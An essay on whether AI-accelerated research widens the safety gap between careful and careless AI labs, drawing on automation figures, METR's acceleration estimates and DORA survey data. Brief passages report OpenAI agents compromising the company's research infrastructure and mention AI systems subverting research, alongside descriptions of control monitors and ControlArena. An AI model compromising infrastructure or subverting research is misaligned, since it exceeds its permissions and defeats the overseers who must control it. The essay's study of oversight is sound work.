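# Will AI-accelerated research widen the gap between careful and careless AI labs?

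## What would it mean for the gap between careful and careless labs to widen?

AI labs are companies that train large, general-purpose AI models and do the research behind the next generation. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; others include Meta, xAI, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks the research into stages in which researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design experiments, run them (often across many machines) and analyse the results. The work includes capability research, which makes AI systems more able, and safety research, which tries to make them controllable, understood and harmless.

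In AI-accelerated research, AI systems write the code, run experiments or lead whole projects, so a lab gets more done in a week. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic also estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, Campbell reported in September (2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

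Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But the volume of code still matters to the question of care, because someone or something has to check it all.

### Testing, review and safety culture

Testing at an AI lab means running new code on cases where engineers know the right answer. It also means running evaluations, which check new models for dangerous abilities or a tendency to cheat or sabotage work.

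Review means that a second person reads a piece of work before the lab relies on it. In software, an engineer submits a proposed change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it is added to the shared code. Bodkin and colleagues describe code review as mainly about understanding the change, which reviewers say is their biggest difficulty. They also cite earlier research in which participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release.

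An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". In a lab, this means the shared habits and incentives that decide whether people report, check and fix hazards when doing so takes time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating culture as something to install, like an operating system. A culture can make it legitimate for a junior employee to overrule a senior one or refuse to go on, though it catches no faults by itself.

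"Careful lab" and "careless lab" mean the two ends of a scale based on observable practices: how much a lab tests, how closely people review its work, whether anyone monitors the AI systems used inside the company, and whether management will stop a project. The labels do not describe motives. Real labs fall along this scale, and the latest grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, range from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

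### A gap in practices and a gap in outcomes

Those grades mostly describe what labs do and disclose. The practice gap is the difference between labs in what they do to find and prevent faults. The outcome gap is the difference in how many faults, or how much risk, get past their checks. People often say "the gap" without specifying which they mean. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced an earlier round of the grades under a headline that "Top Performers Widen the Gap", which referred to the practice gap. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

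People can carry out a good practice badly. The IAEA group thought sound procedures were not enough if staff applied them mechanically, and it expected every organisation that read its advice to reply, "But this is what we do already". Bodkin and colleagues found a possible example in open-source AI projects. Among pull requests with no detectable AI use, excluding those from accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share that a second person reviewed stayed at roughly 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026, while the number of human comments per line of code fell to 46% of its starting level. A checklist that recorded only whether a review took place would have missed this fall. Bodkin and colleagues read it as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention, though fewer comments need not mean worse review, since automated tools may now deal with the trivial points first.

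Written policies are even less direct evidence of outcomes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. A low score could mean that a company has a poor risk culture or only that its policy leaves the subject out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors go beyond checking that a policy exists and judge whether the organisation looks for its errors before they become incidents.

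A third quantity, the "oversight gap", has a similar name but describes a shortfall within a single lab. Chan and colleagues define it as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. This gap could grow at every lab while the distance between labs stayed the same.

### Two labs, ten faults

Suppose two labs each ship 100 changes a week, and each lab's changes contain 10 faults. Lab A catches 90% of its faults and lab B catches 50%, so A misses 1 fault a week and B misses 5.

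Now AI multiplies the output of both labs by five, while the rate of faults per change and each lab's catch rate stay the same. Each lab produces 50 faults a week, of which 5 escape at A and 25 at B. The difference between the labs has grown from 4 escaped faults a week to 20, but the ratio is still five to one, so the gap has widened only if it is measured as a difference.

Researchers who track health inequalities face the same ambiguity. *Measurement of social inequalities in health* describes a hypothetical health programme that reaches 40% of the richest people and 20% of the poorest, and later 60% and 30%. The ratio stays at two while the difference grows from 20 percentage points to 30. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) warn in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* that the choice of measure can influence the conclusion, and that their field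 has not agreed on which measure is more meaningful.

The absolute number of escaped faults and the ratio between labs are both useful measures for AI labs. The absolute number matters if an escaped fault can harm people outside the company, because 25 escapes are worse for the public than 5, whatever happened at the other lab. The ratio is a better guide to whether AI itself favours the careful lab.

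Whether a relative gap widens can also depend on whether one counts faults caught or faults missed. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* makes the same point about disease, where relative inequality depends on whether one counts the people who have it or the people who do not. Suppose lab A goes from catching 90% of faults to 99%, and lab B from 50% to 90%. A's lead in faults caught shrinks from 1.8 times to 1.1 times, so someone who looked only at practices would report that B had nearly caught up. But B goes from missing five times as many faults as A to missing ten times as many.

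### Amplification as an interaction

A common claim about AI in software is that it amplifies what is already there, and DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, makes it in so many words: DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, call AI an amplifier of both strengths and dysfunctions. Put as a formula, the claim is about one term:

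outcome = a + b(AI use) + c(quality of practice) + d(AI use × quality)

Here a is the starting level, b is the effect of AI where practice is poor, and c is the effect of good practice without AI. The interaction coefficient, d, is how much the effect of AI changes as practice gets better. If d is zero, AI has the same effect on every lab. When the outcome is bad, such as escaped faults, amplification means that d is negative, because AI then does less harm, or more good, in labs with better practice.

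In the two-lab example, quality is 1 for A and 0 for B, so b is the change at B when AI arrives and b + d is the change at A. Both labs produce more changes but are no better or worse at catching faults. Weekly escapes still rise by 20 at B and by 4 at A, so d is −16 in raw counts, which looks like strong amplification. Per 100 changes, B still lets through 5 faults and A still lets through 1, so b and d are both zero. A fair test for amplification therefore uses faults per change or the logarithm of the counts, which rises by the same amount at both labs when their counts grow by the same factor.

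More output alone therefore widens the absolute gap in outcomes. It can also widen the relative gap in totals if the labs speed up by different amounts. If B's output rises tenfold and A's rises fivefold, 50 faults escape at B and 5 at A, a ratio of ten, even though both labs check each change as well as before.

A real interaction looks like the one that *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found in open-source software. It compared projects that had adopted coding agents (AI systems that write and submit whole changes), with and without shared instructions for the AI, such as coding standards, stored alongside the code. Agents increased the number of commits (saved changes) by similar amounts in all the groups, 28% to 38%, but their effect on quality differed. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects without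 such instructions and by 27% in projects with them. The complexity comparison is observational and covers only projects where an agent was the first AI tool. Teams that write instructions may simply be more disciplined, or use better models, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis. The result shows that such an interaction can occur and be measured, but not how large it would be in AI labs.

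### Four possible results

Suppose output has grown fivefold at both labs and the number of faults per change has stayed the same. Four results are then possible, depending on what happens to the catch rates.

| Result | Caught at A | Caught at B | Escapes at A | Escapes at B | Difference | Ratio | Total escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90% | 50% | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Mere scaling | 90% | 50% | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
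| Amplification | 90% | 20% | 5 | 40 | 35 | 8 | 45 |
| Levelling up | 90% | 90% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Convergence downward | 50% | 50% | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 50 |

In mere scaling, the labs keep their habits, and the gap widens only because the volume of work grows. In the version of amplification shown, B's reviewers receive five times as many changes and are so overloaded that they now catch only one fault in five. Amplification could equally happen because A uses AI to check its work more thoroughly and B does not.

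Levelling is the opposite of amplification, and it is good news when it happens because the weaker lab improves. One reason to take the possibility seriously is that Anthropic ran an automated reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But if both labs in the example use such a tool and each stops a third of the faults that now escape, A goes from 5 to 3.3 and B from 25 to 16.7, so the public is better off but the ratio is still five. The ratio falls only if the tool helps B more, perhaps because B's people miss easy faults that A's weeded out long ago.

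The gap also closes through downward convergence, in which Lab A gets worse until it matches Lab B. This case has the highest total in the table. Something similar may be happening with commitments to pause development at set danger thresholds. Axios reported that, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments. These four include the three highest-graded labs. This is a change in stated practice, and its effect on outcomes is unknown.

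The interaction term, d, is +4 per 100 changes whether B rises to A's standard or A sinks to B's. The two cases differ in b, which is −4 in the first and zero in the second. So a finding that AI has narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers means little unless we know which of them moved.

Sorting labs into these rows would require knowing each lab's faults per change before and after AI. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often AI-introduced errors get past human reviewers. They propose that companies randomly sample AI-generated work and record who reviewed each piece, what defects were found, when, and how serious they were. Severity matters because the example treats all faults alike, and one flaw in a safety test could outweigh a hundred ordinary bugs. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to be hard to compare, since one may count a quick glance as review while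 another counts only a detailed audit.

The records are also biased because labs can only record the faults they find. Before AI, lab A would log nine caught faults a week and lab B five, so A would look like the sloppier company. Recording whether each fault was found in review or only once the code was in use corrects part of this bias, but both labs' records still omit the faults that nobody finds.

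## How much of the labs' research does AI do, and do all labs gain the same speed?

More output alone lets more faults through, so whether AI widens the gap depends partly on which labs it speeds up and by how much. Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI published its own that month, in *Research acceleration*. Bodkin and colleagues cite public statements by company leaders for the share of code that AI writes at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's share comes from a securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

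| Company | AI's share of new code | Other measure of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 90% (September 2026) | Claude leads 26% of research and development (August 2026), up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | 80% | 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work in research (August 2026) |
| Google | 75% | No comparable figure |
| xAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

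The code shares measure slightly different things. Google's covers the whole company, most of which does no AI research, and refers to code that engineers have approved. The six developers in the last row appear to have published nothing similar about their research, so outsiders do not know how much of it AI does. They may use coding agents as heavily as OpenAI does.

### Who decides that AI "leads" a task

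Anthropic took the word "leads" from a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leads" is AL4. In August 2026 Anthropic placed over 90% of its research at "AI collaborates" or higher, and none at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, described how Anthropic measured AI's part in its internal work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement.

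So Anthropic's model rates its own contribution. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to check such figures. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may also make the change in the work look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below the threshold between collaborating and leading, a moderate improvement in the model could have moved many of them over it at once.

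OpenAI instead compared the hours its agents ran with the hours its researchers worked. The agents' total was lower until June 2026, but by mid-August it was about three times the researchers'. Agent hours are easy to add, though, and some are surely wasted. The frequency of human intervention is more informative. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

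### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer could mean for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas production function, each researcher's total output then grows by

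(growth in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's estimate of the rise in researcher output hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this model assumes. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers move their time to it, and they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding about 23 times faster per hour. Kwa estimates that their output then rises 2.75-fold. If code can stand in for other work, researchers code most of the day and need only a fivefold hourly gain to produce that much code, and the estimated rise is 2.91-fold.

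The bigger uncertainty is whether the new code is as useful as the old. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and it speeds up unimportant code most. Rough corrections for both bring the estimate down to about 2. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The simple formula would convert that to 6.7 times the researcher output. A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter more likely reflects a change in what the company counts, or a large increase in less valuable code.

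Even a researcher who works much faster has to wait for computing power to test ideas. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

pace of research = (researcher output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With the same chips, 2.83 times the researcher output gives only 1.77 times the pace. Doubling the pace would require about 3.5 times the output.

Choosing what to try next is another constraint, though it may be shrinking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

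Better data could narrow these estimates. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers divide their time. This would distinguish Kwa's two cases, because coding takes up 17% of the working day in one and 83% in the other. They also propose tracking incidents in which AI systems subvert the research, and capital's share of research spending, which should rise if companies replace labour with computing power. Bodkin and colleagues object that most such metrics lag behind events, and that nobody has said what values would be too high.

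### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The best estimate of speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They focused more on results than on activity, using Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

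METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so the doubling may not carry over to messier work. The gain comes mainly from AI that assists researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

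Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has also given different accounts to different audiences. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

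Staff surveys provide inconclusive evidence of how much AI speeds up research. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold (Quartz, 2026). Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains from AI.

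Analysts also disagree about how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Kwa calculates that they must produce 3.5 times as much, while Greenblatt guesses around 5 times in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, suggests that it may take about 10 times by now, because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner and AI must then help more and more to maintain the new pace. Anthropic had earlier estimated an even higher requirement of roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, or about 40 times if that gain was fourfold.

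A lab with somewhat better AI tools gains little on its rivals if doubling progress takes 40 times the labour, but a great deal if it takes 3.5 times.

### Who gets the speed-up

METR's estimate of a doubling applies only to Anthropic. The estimate fell to a factor of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, but this does not show that rivals gain less. METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

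A lab can use its newest models before anyone else can buy them. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic did so with Mythos and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

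Kwa's quarterly figures allow a rough estimate of how much slower a lab's research would be if it adopted AI later. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. A lab that followed the same path two quarters later would be at 2.5 when Anthropic was at 8. By the formulas above, its researchers would produce 1.6 times as much as before AI, compared with 2.8 times at Anthropic. With equal compute, its research would go 1.3 times as fast as before, compared with 1.8 times at Anthropic. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones, so a lab that relies on them might be in roughly this position. The comparison assumes that the lab would use the models as well as Anthropic does. Anthropic's redactions suggest it thinks rivals could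 still learn something from how it works.

A lab can also buy access to a rival's public models, but heavy use is expensive. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. OpenAI pays only its own costs, while a competitor would pay the list price or negotiate a discount. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at outside customers' prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

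Labs' research speeds also differ because some have more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute and equally productive researchers works at about 35% of the rival's pace. If AI then raises researcher output by the same factor at both labs, the ratio of their speeds stays the same and the absolute difference grows. But the formula assumes that labour can make up for missing compute fairly easily. If progress is instead limited by how many experiments a lab can run, AI speeds up the lab with less compute by a smaller factor, and the ratio widens too. Bodkin and colleagues consider the leading labs the larger and more immediate threat partly because those labs have the frontier models, the compute and the data.

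### Are the most automated labs also the most careful?

The three companies with the highest safety grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also report high levels of research automation. But the grades partly reward disclosure, so an open lab gets a better grade and also lets outsiders see how much it has automated. A secretive lab that had automated most of its research would look both careless and slow to adopt AI.

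Suppose careful labs really do gain more speed from AI. In the earlier example, lab A let 1 fault through each week and lab B let 5 through. If AI multiplies A's output by five and B's by only two, and both check as well as before, A will let 5 faults through each week and B will let 10 through. The ratio falls from five to two, even though B checks no better than before. The difference rises from 4 to 5, and the public faces 15 escaped faults a week instead of 6. If B later gets the same speed-up as A, the ratio returns to five.

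The faster lab will probably also have the more powerful models, whose faults can do more damage. Such labs have had problems despite good safety grades. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure.

### Borrowed safety tools

Weaker labs could partly catch up by adopting checks that others have built. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research built ControlArena, a software library for experiments in AI control, the study of how to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. Some labs already use outside methods to measure automation. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's automation scale, and OpenAI uses Epoch AI's classification of research tasks.

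Someone still has to run the tools and act on what they find. At Anthropic, one monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, IT之家 reports. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. A weaker lab could install similar monitors without assigning anyone to read those 50 transcripts, or without giving the reviewers authority to stop a project. After its incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, a decision that management had to make.

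Bodkin and colleagues add that control systems are also software, which people must understand to rely on it. A lab that copies a monitor without that understanding may gain less from it than the lab that built it.

Outside help may also be reaching the labs unevenly. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its list does not include xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, the three labs that received an F, although other evaluators may have worked with them.

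## Does AI amplify what software teams already do well or badly?

Nobody has compared how AI changes fault rates at careful and careless labs. The closest study is a survey of ordinary software teams, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), in which DeBellis and colleagues call AI an amplifier.

DORA (formerly short for DevOps Research and Assessment) grew out of research on software teams that began in 2013, and it joined Google Cloud in 2018. DevOps means, roughly, that the people who write software also help to release and run it. DORA judges teams mainly by how they release software.

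Throughput is how many changes a team delivers and how fast. DORA asks how often the team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how long the team needs to recover from a failed release. Delivery instability is how often releases go wrong. To measure it, DORA asks what percentage of releases cause an outage or another problem that needs a fix, and what percentage are unplanned repairs of a bug that users ran into.

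The share of releases that go wrong varies widely between teams. In 2025, 17% of respondents said that at most 4% of their releases went wrong, while 38% said more than 16% did. Both instability questions are about shares of releases, so the answers do not rise merely because a team releases more often. Instability is therefore fairly close to the rate of faults per change, which is the measure needed for a fair test of amplification.

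### How the survey worked

The survey ran from June 13 to July 21, 2025, and 4,867 people in more than 100 countries answered it. DORA found most of them through blog posts, email and social media, and used a paid panel to enlarge groups that would otherwise have been too small. Because the full survey was too long for one person, DORA randomly gave each person one of four overlapping versions. Its researchers also interviewed 78 people who work on software, all but two in the United States.

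The researchers scored AI adoption by combining three answers: how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted the quality of its output, and how often they turned to it to solve problems. These answers tended to rise and fall together. Asking only whether people used AI would have revealed little, since 90% did.

Because the adoption score includes trust in AI, it is awkward to use for questions about safety. If two engineers both use AI all day, the one who accepts most of its code scores higher than the one who distrusts it and tests every line. So if higher adoption scores go with more failed releases, misplaced trust may be part of the reason.

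DORA then compared people with similar traits, working conditions and processes who differed in AI adoption. It reported the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. An estimate of 0.2 for throughput would mean that people one standard deviation higher in AI adoption reported throughput 0.2 standard deviations higher. Each estimate has an 89% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 89% probability if the model is right. Nobody assigned AI to teams at random, and the researchers now prefer to call their results comparisons rather than effects, the term they used in 2024.

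### Faster releases, but still more failures

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025 the throughput result reversed. People with higher AI adoption reported faster delivery, but they still reported more instability. The association with instability was the second largest of the ten that DORA measured, after the association with feeling more effective at work.

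DORA thinks that people learned to use AI better and that the tools improved. But it did not follow the same people from year to year, and it changed its scale from percentages to standard deviations, so the two surveys do not show whether the association with instability grew or shrank. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the numbers were better than the year before, though "not a huge improvement".

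The added instability may arise because AI lets people write more code at once, and larger batches are harder to review. Larger releases would also fail more often even if each change were as good as before. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a release of 10 changes fails 9.6% of the time and a release of 20 fails 18.2% of the time, nearly twice as often. The published results don't rule out either explanation.

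People with higher AI adoption also rated their code as better. Across the whole survey, 59% thought AI had improved their code and 10% thought AI had made it worse. Code can improve while more releases fail if problems arise later, when other teams have to test and release the code, which is roughly DORA's explanation. The same pattern could also appear if people overrate AI's code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

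### Seven practices that go with larger gains

The amplifier claim is about differences between teams, so average results cannot support it. To test it, DORA picked 15 practices that might help teams benefit from AI and checked whether each one changed the association between AI adoption and an outcome. That change is the interaction term, d, in the formula for amplification. DORA found substantial evidence of an interaction for seven of the practices.

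Among the outcomes, individual effectiveness is how productive, focused and useful people felt, and friction is how much obstacles hindered their work. Organisational performance includes profit, market share and customer satisfaction. An internal platform is a company's shared set of tools for building, testing and releasing software. A rollback undoes a change that has gone wrong.

| Practice | What higher AI adoption goes with where the practice is strong | Where the practice is weakest |
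|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-known position on AI use | More individual effectiveness, better organisational performance, less friction and, less certainly, more throughput | No association established |
| Healthy internal data | Better organisational performance | No association established |
| Internal data that AI tools can reach | More individual effectiveness, better code | No association established |
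| Version control: frequent commits | A large increase in individual effectiveness | Still a medium increase |
| Version control: frequent rollbacks | Better team performance | No association established |
| Small batches | Better product performance and less friction, but little or no gain in individual effectiveness | Nothing established for product performance or friction, but a large increase in individual effectiveness |
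| Focus on users | Better team performance | A large decrease in team performance |
| Good internal platforms | Better organisational performance, but more friction | No association established for organisational performance |

Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, wrote that AI "doesn't fix a team; it amplifies what's already there". The survey gives better evidence that AI amplifies strengths than that it amplifies weaknesses. Teams that focused on their users' needs reported better team performance as AI adoption rose, while teams that paid little attention to those needs reported worse performance. No other weakness turned a good association with AI into a bad one. Where other practices were weak, the survey mostly could not establish any benefit from AI, though people who rarely committed their changes still felt more effective with it.

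A gap can widen without AI harming the weaker team, if AI raises a strong team's performance and does nothing for a weak one. In the formula, b is then about zero and d is positive, since higher is better for these outcomes. An example in DORA's report is a trial of AI tools at Adidas, the sportswear company. Teams that could work independently and got quick feedback became 20% to 30% more productive, as measured by commits, pull requests and how fast they delivered features. Teams whose work depended on a slow central business system gained little or nothing. These figures measure output but not failures.

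Fifteen practices and ten outcomes give 150 possible interactions, and if the researchers tested most of them, a few should look convincing by chance. DORA guarded against this by assuming in its model that interactions are small, so only fairly strong data would produce a large estimate. A second survey should still test the same seven practices before anyone treats them as established.

Several of the practices also have little to do with care. The score for a clear position on AI depends on how well people know the rules and depends little on what the rules say. It also rises when people feel that their employer expects them to use AI and supports experiments with it. A company that clearly told its engineers to keep AI out of critical code could lose points on both counts, while one that told them to use AI everywhere and skip review could score well.

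Working in small batches is closer to what a careful lab would do, because small changes are easier to check. As AI adoption rose, small batches were associated with better products and less friction, but also with a smaller increase in how effective people felt. DORA calls this reduction slight, although its chart shows a large increase where batches are very large and no established increase where they are very small. DORA attributes this to people feeling effective when AI quickly gives them a lot of code. If AI researchers react the same way, those who keep their changes small will feel that AI helps them least, even if their work turns out better.

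DORA reports a similar result for teams that regularly map every step between an idea and its release to find where work gets stuck. AI adoption was associated with a larger gain in organisational performance among these teams than among other teams. A team that finds its code waiting for review, for example, can use AI to help reviewers instead of adding more code to the queue.

### Do careful teams avoid the added instability?

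The published model links the seven practices to seven outcomes, from code quality to organisational performance, but delivery instability is not among them. This is the most important omission for AI labs, because failed releases are the closest thing in the survey to faults that get past a lab's checks. The survey therefore does not show that careful teams escape the added instability.

Teams that often rolled back, or undid, changes reported better team performance as AI adoption rose, but DORA says that relying on rollbacks does not directly reduce instability. A rollback limits the damage after a release has failed.

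Good internal platforms were even associated with slightly more instability, regardless of a team's use of AI, and DORA had found the same in 2024. This may reflect risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. A good platform makes failures easy to fix, so teams experiment more and accept more small failures. That may be sensible for an online shop, which can restore yesterday's version of its site, but an AI lab cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

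DORA's summaries go further than its data. Harvey (2025) wrote in *DORA 2025* that AI often reduces stability "if your foundation isn't solid", which suggests that teams with a solid foundation are safe. The published results do not establish this, though it may be true and would fit the common-sense view that good testing catches bad code whoever wrote it. The results also do not show that careful teams suffer as much as careless ones. Interactions are harder to detect than average effects, not every respondent answered every question, and the analysis assumes that interactions are small, which makes a modest one easy to miss.

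The survey's other findings do not settle the question. DORA sorted teams into seven types and found that 40% of respondents belonged to two types that combined high throughput with low instability. Since nearly all respondents used AI, many of these teams must have been stable while using it. But DORA did not use AI adoption to define the types, and a single survey cannot show whether the same teams were more stable before they adopted AI. Another 7% of respondents belonged to a type with strong products, effective people and very unstable releases. So a team can be excellent at its work and still let many failures through, and the same could be true of an AI lab.

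If good practice gives no protection from the added instability, the relative gap in failures can shrink even as strong and weak teams both get worse. Suppose 5% of releases fail at a strong team and 15% at a weak one, and AI adds two percentage points to both rates. The ratio of the weak team's failure rate to the strong team's then falls from 3 to about 2.4. If the strong team also speeds up more, as with labs A and B earlier, the ratio of total failures falls further. These numbers are invented, but the survey doesn't rule out this pattern.

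### Can speed make up for the failures?

DORA tested whether instability did less harm where AI adoption was high and found no evidence that it did. Instability still went with worse product performance and more burnout. This counts against some people's argument that instability matters less when AI also helps teams fix problems quickly. DORA is less strict in its chapter on internal platforms, where it calls a slight increase in instability a manageable tradeoff for better overall performance.

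InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) reported that DORA followed the survey in May 2026 with a guide to help companies work out whether AI pays. The guide, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), uses the example of an imaginary company with 500 technical staff. At first the company makes 50 releases a year, and 5% of them fail. Each failure takes four hours to fix, and each hour of downtime costs $100,000. With AI, the company makes 56 releases a year, and 6% of them fail.

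A 12% increase in releases brings a 34% increase in failures, from 2.5 to 3.36 a year. The extra downtime costs $344,000, which is small compared with gains of about $12 million, mostly from developers' time. After the costs of tools, training and disruption in the first few months, the company is $3.3 million better off in the first year.

This positive result depends on failures being cheap. In the example, an average failure costs $400,000. If it cost a little over $4 million, the extra failures would wipe out the first-year gain. A serious failure at an AI lab could cost far more, and people outside the company might bear much of the cost, so accepting more failures could be profitable for a lab even when it leaves the public worse off.

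DORA now also treats the added instability as temporary. It expects performance to dip while people learn to use AI and then rise above its starting point, in a J-curve. The imaginary company loses 15% of its productivity for three months. The 2025 data give some reason to doubt that instability passes so quickly, because the median AI user in the survey already had 16 months of experience and higher adoption was still associated with more failures. Perhaps each new generation of tools starts a new dip, in which case AI labs might spend most of their time in one, since their staff get new models every few months.

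The guide takes its findings on throughput and instability from the 2025 survey and contains no new measurement of either. Löbbert-Passing and Dong (2026), in *How to unlock true ROI in software development*, still called that survey the latest DORA research in June 2026. Google Cloud's *2025 DORA State of AI-assisted Software Development report* (2025) offers the 2025 edition of the annual report.

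### From software teams to AI labs

The survey covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether AI adoption or instability came first. Teams with many failed releases might turn to AI because they need help. Surveying the same teams each year could at least show whether instability rose after AI adoption did.

Each person also reported their own use of AI and how well things were going. Someone who likes AI may answer all the questions positively, which would create an association between adoption and good results even if AI did nothing. This is a weaker explanation for the finding on instability, because an enthusiast has no obvious reason to report more failed releases. If enthusiasm biases that result, it probably makes the association look too small. The bias is more likely to inflate the gains that support the amplifier claim, because most of them are people's ratings of themselves,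 their teams or their companies.

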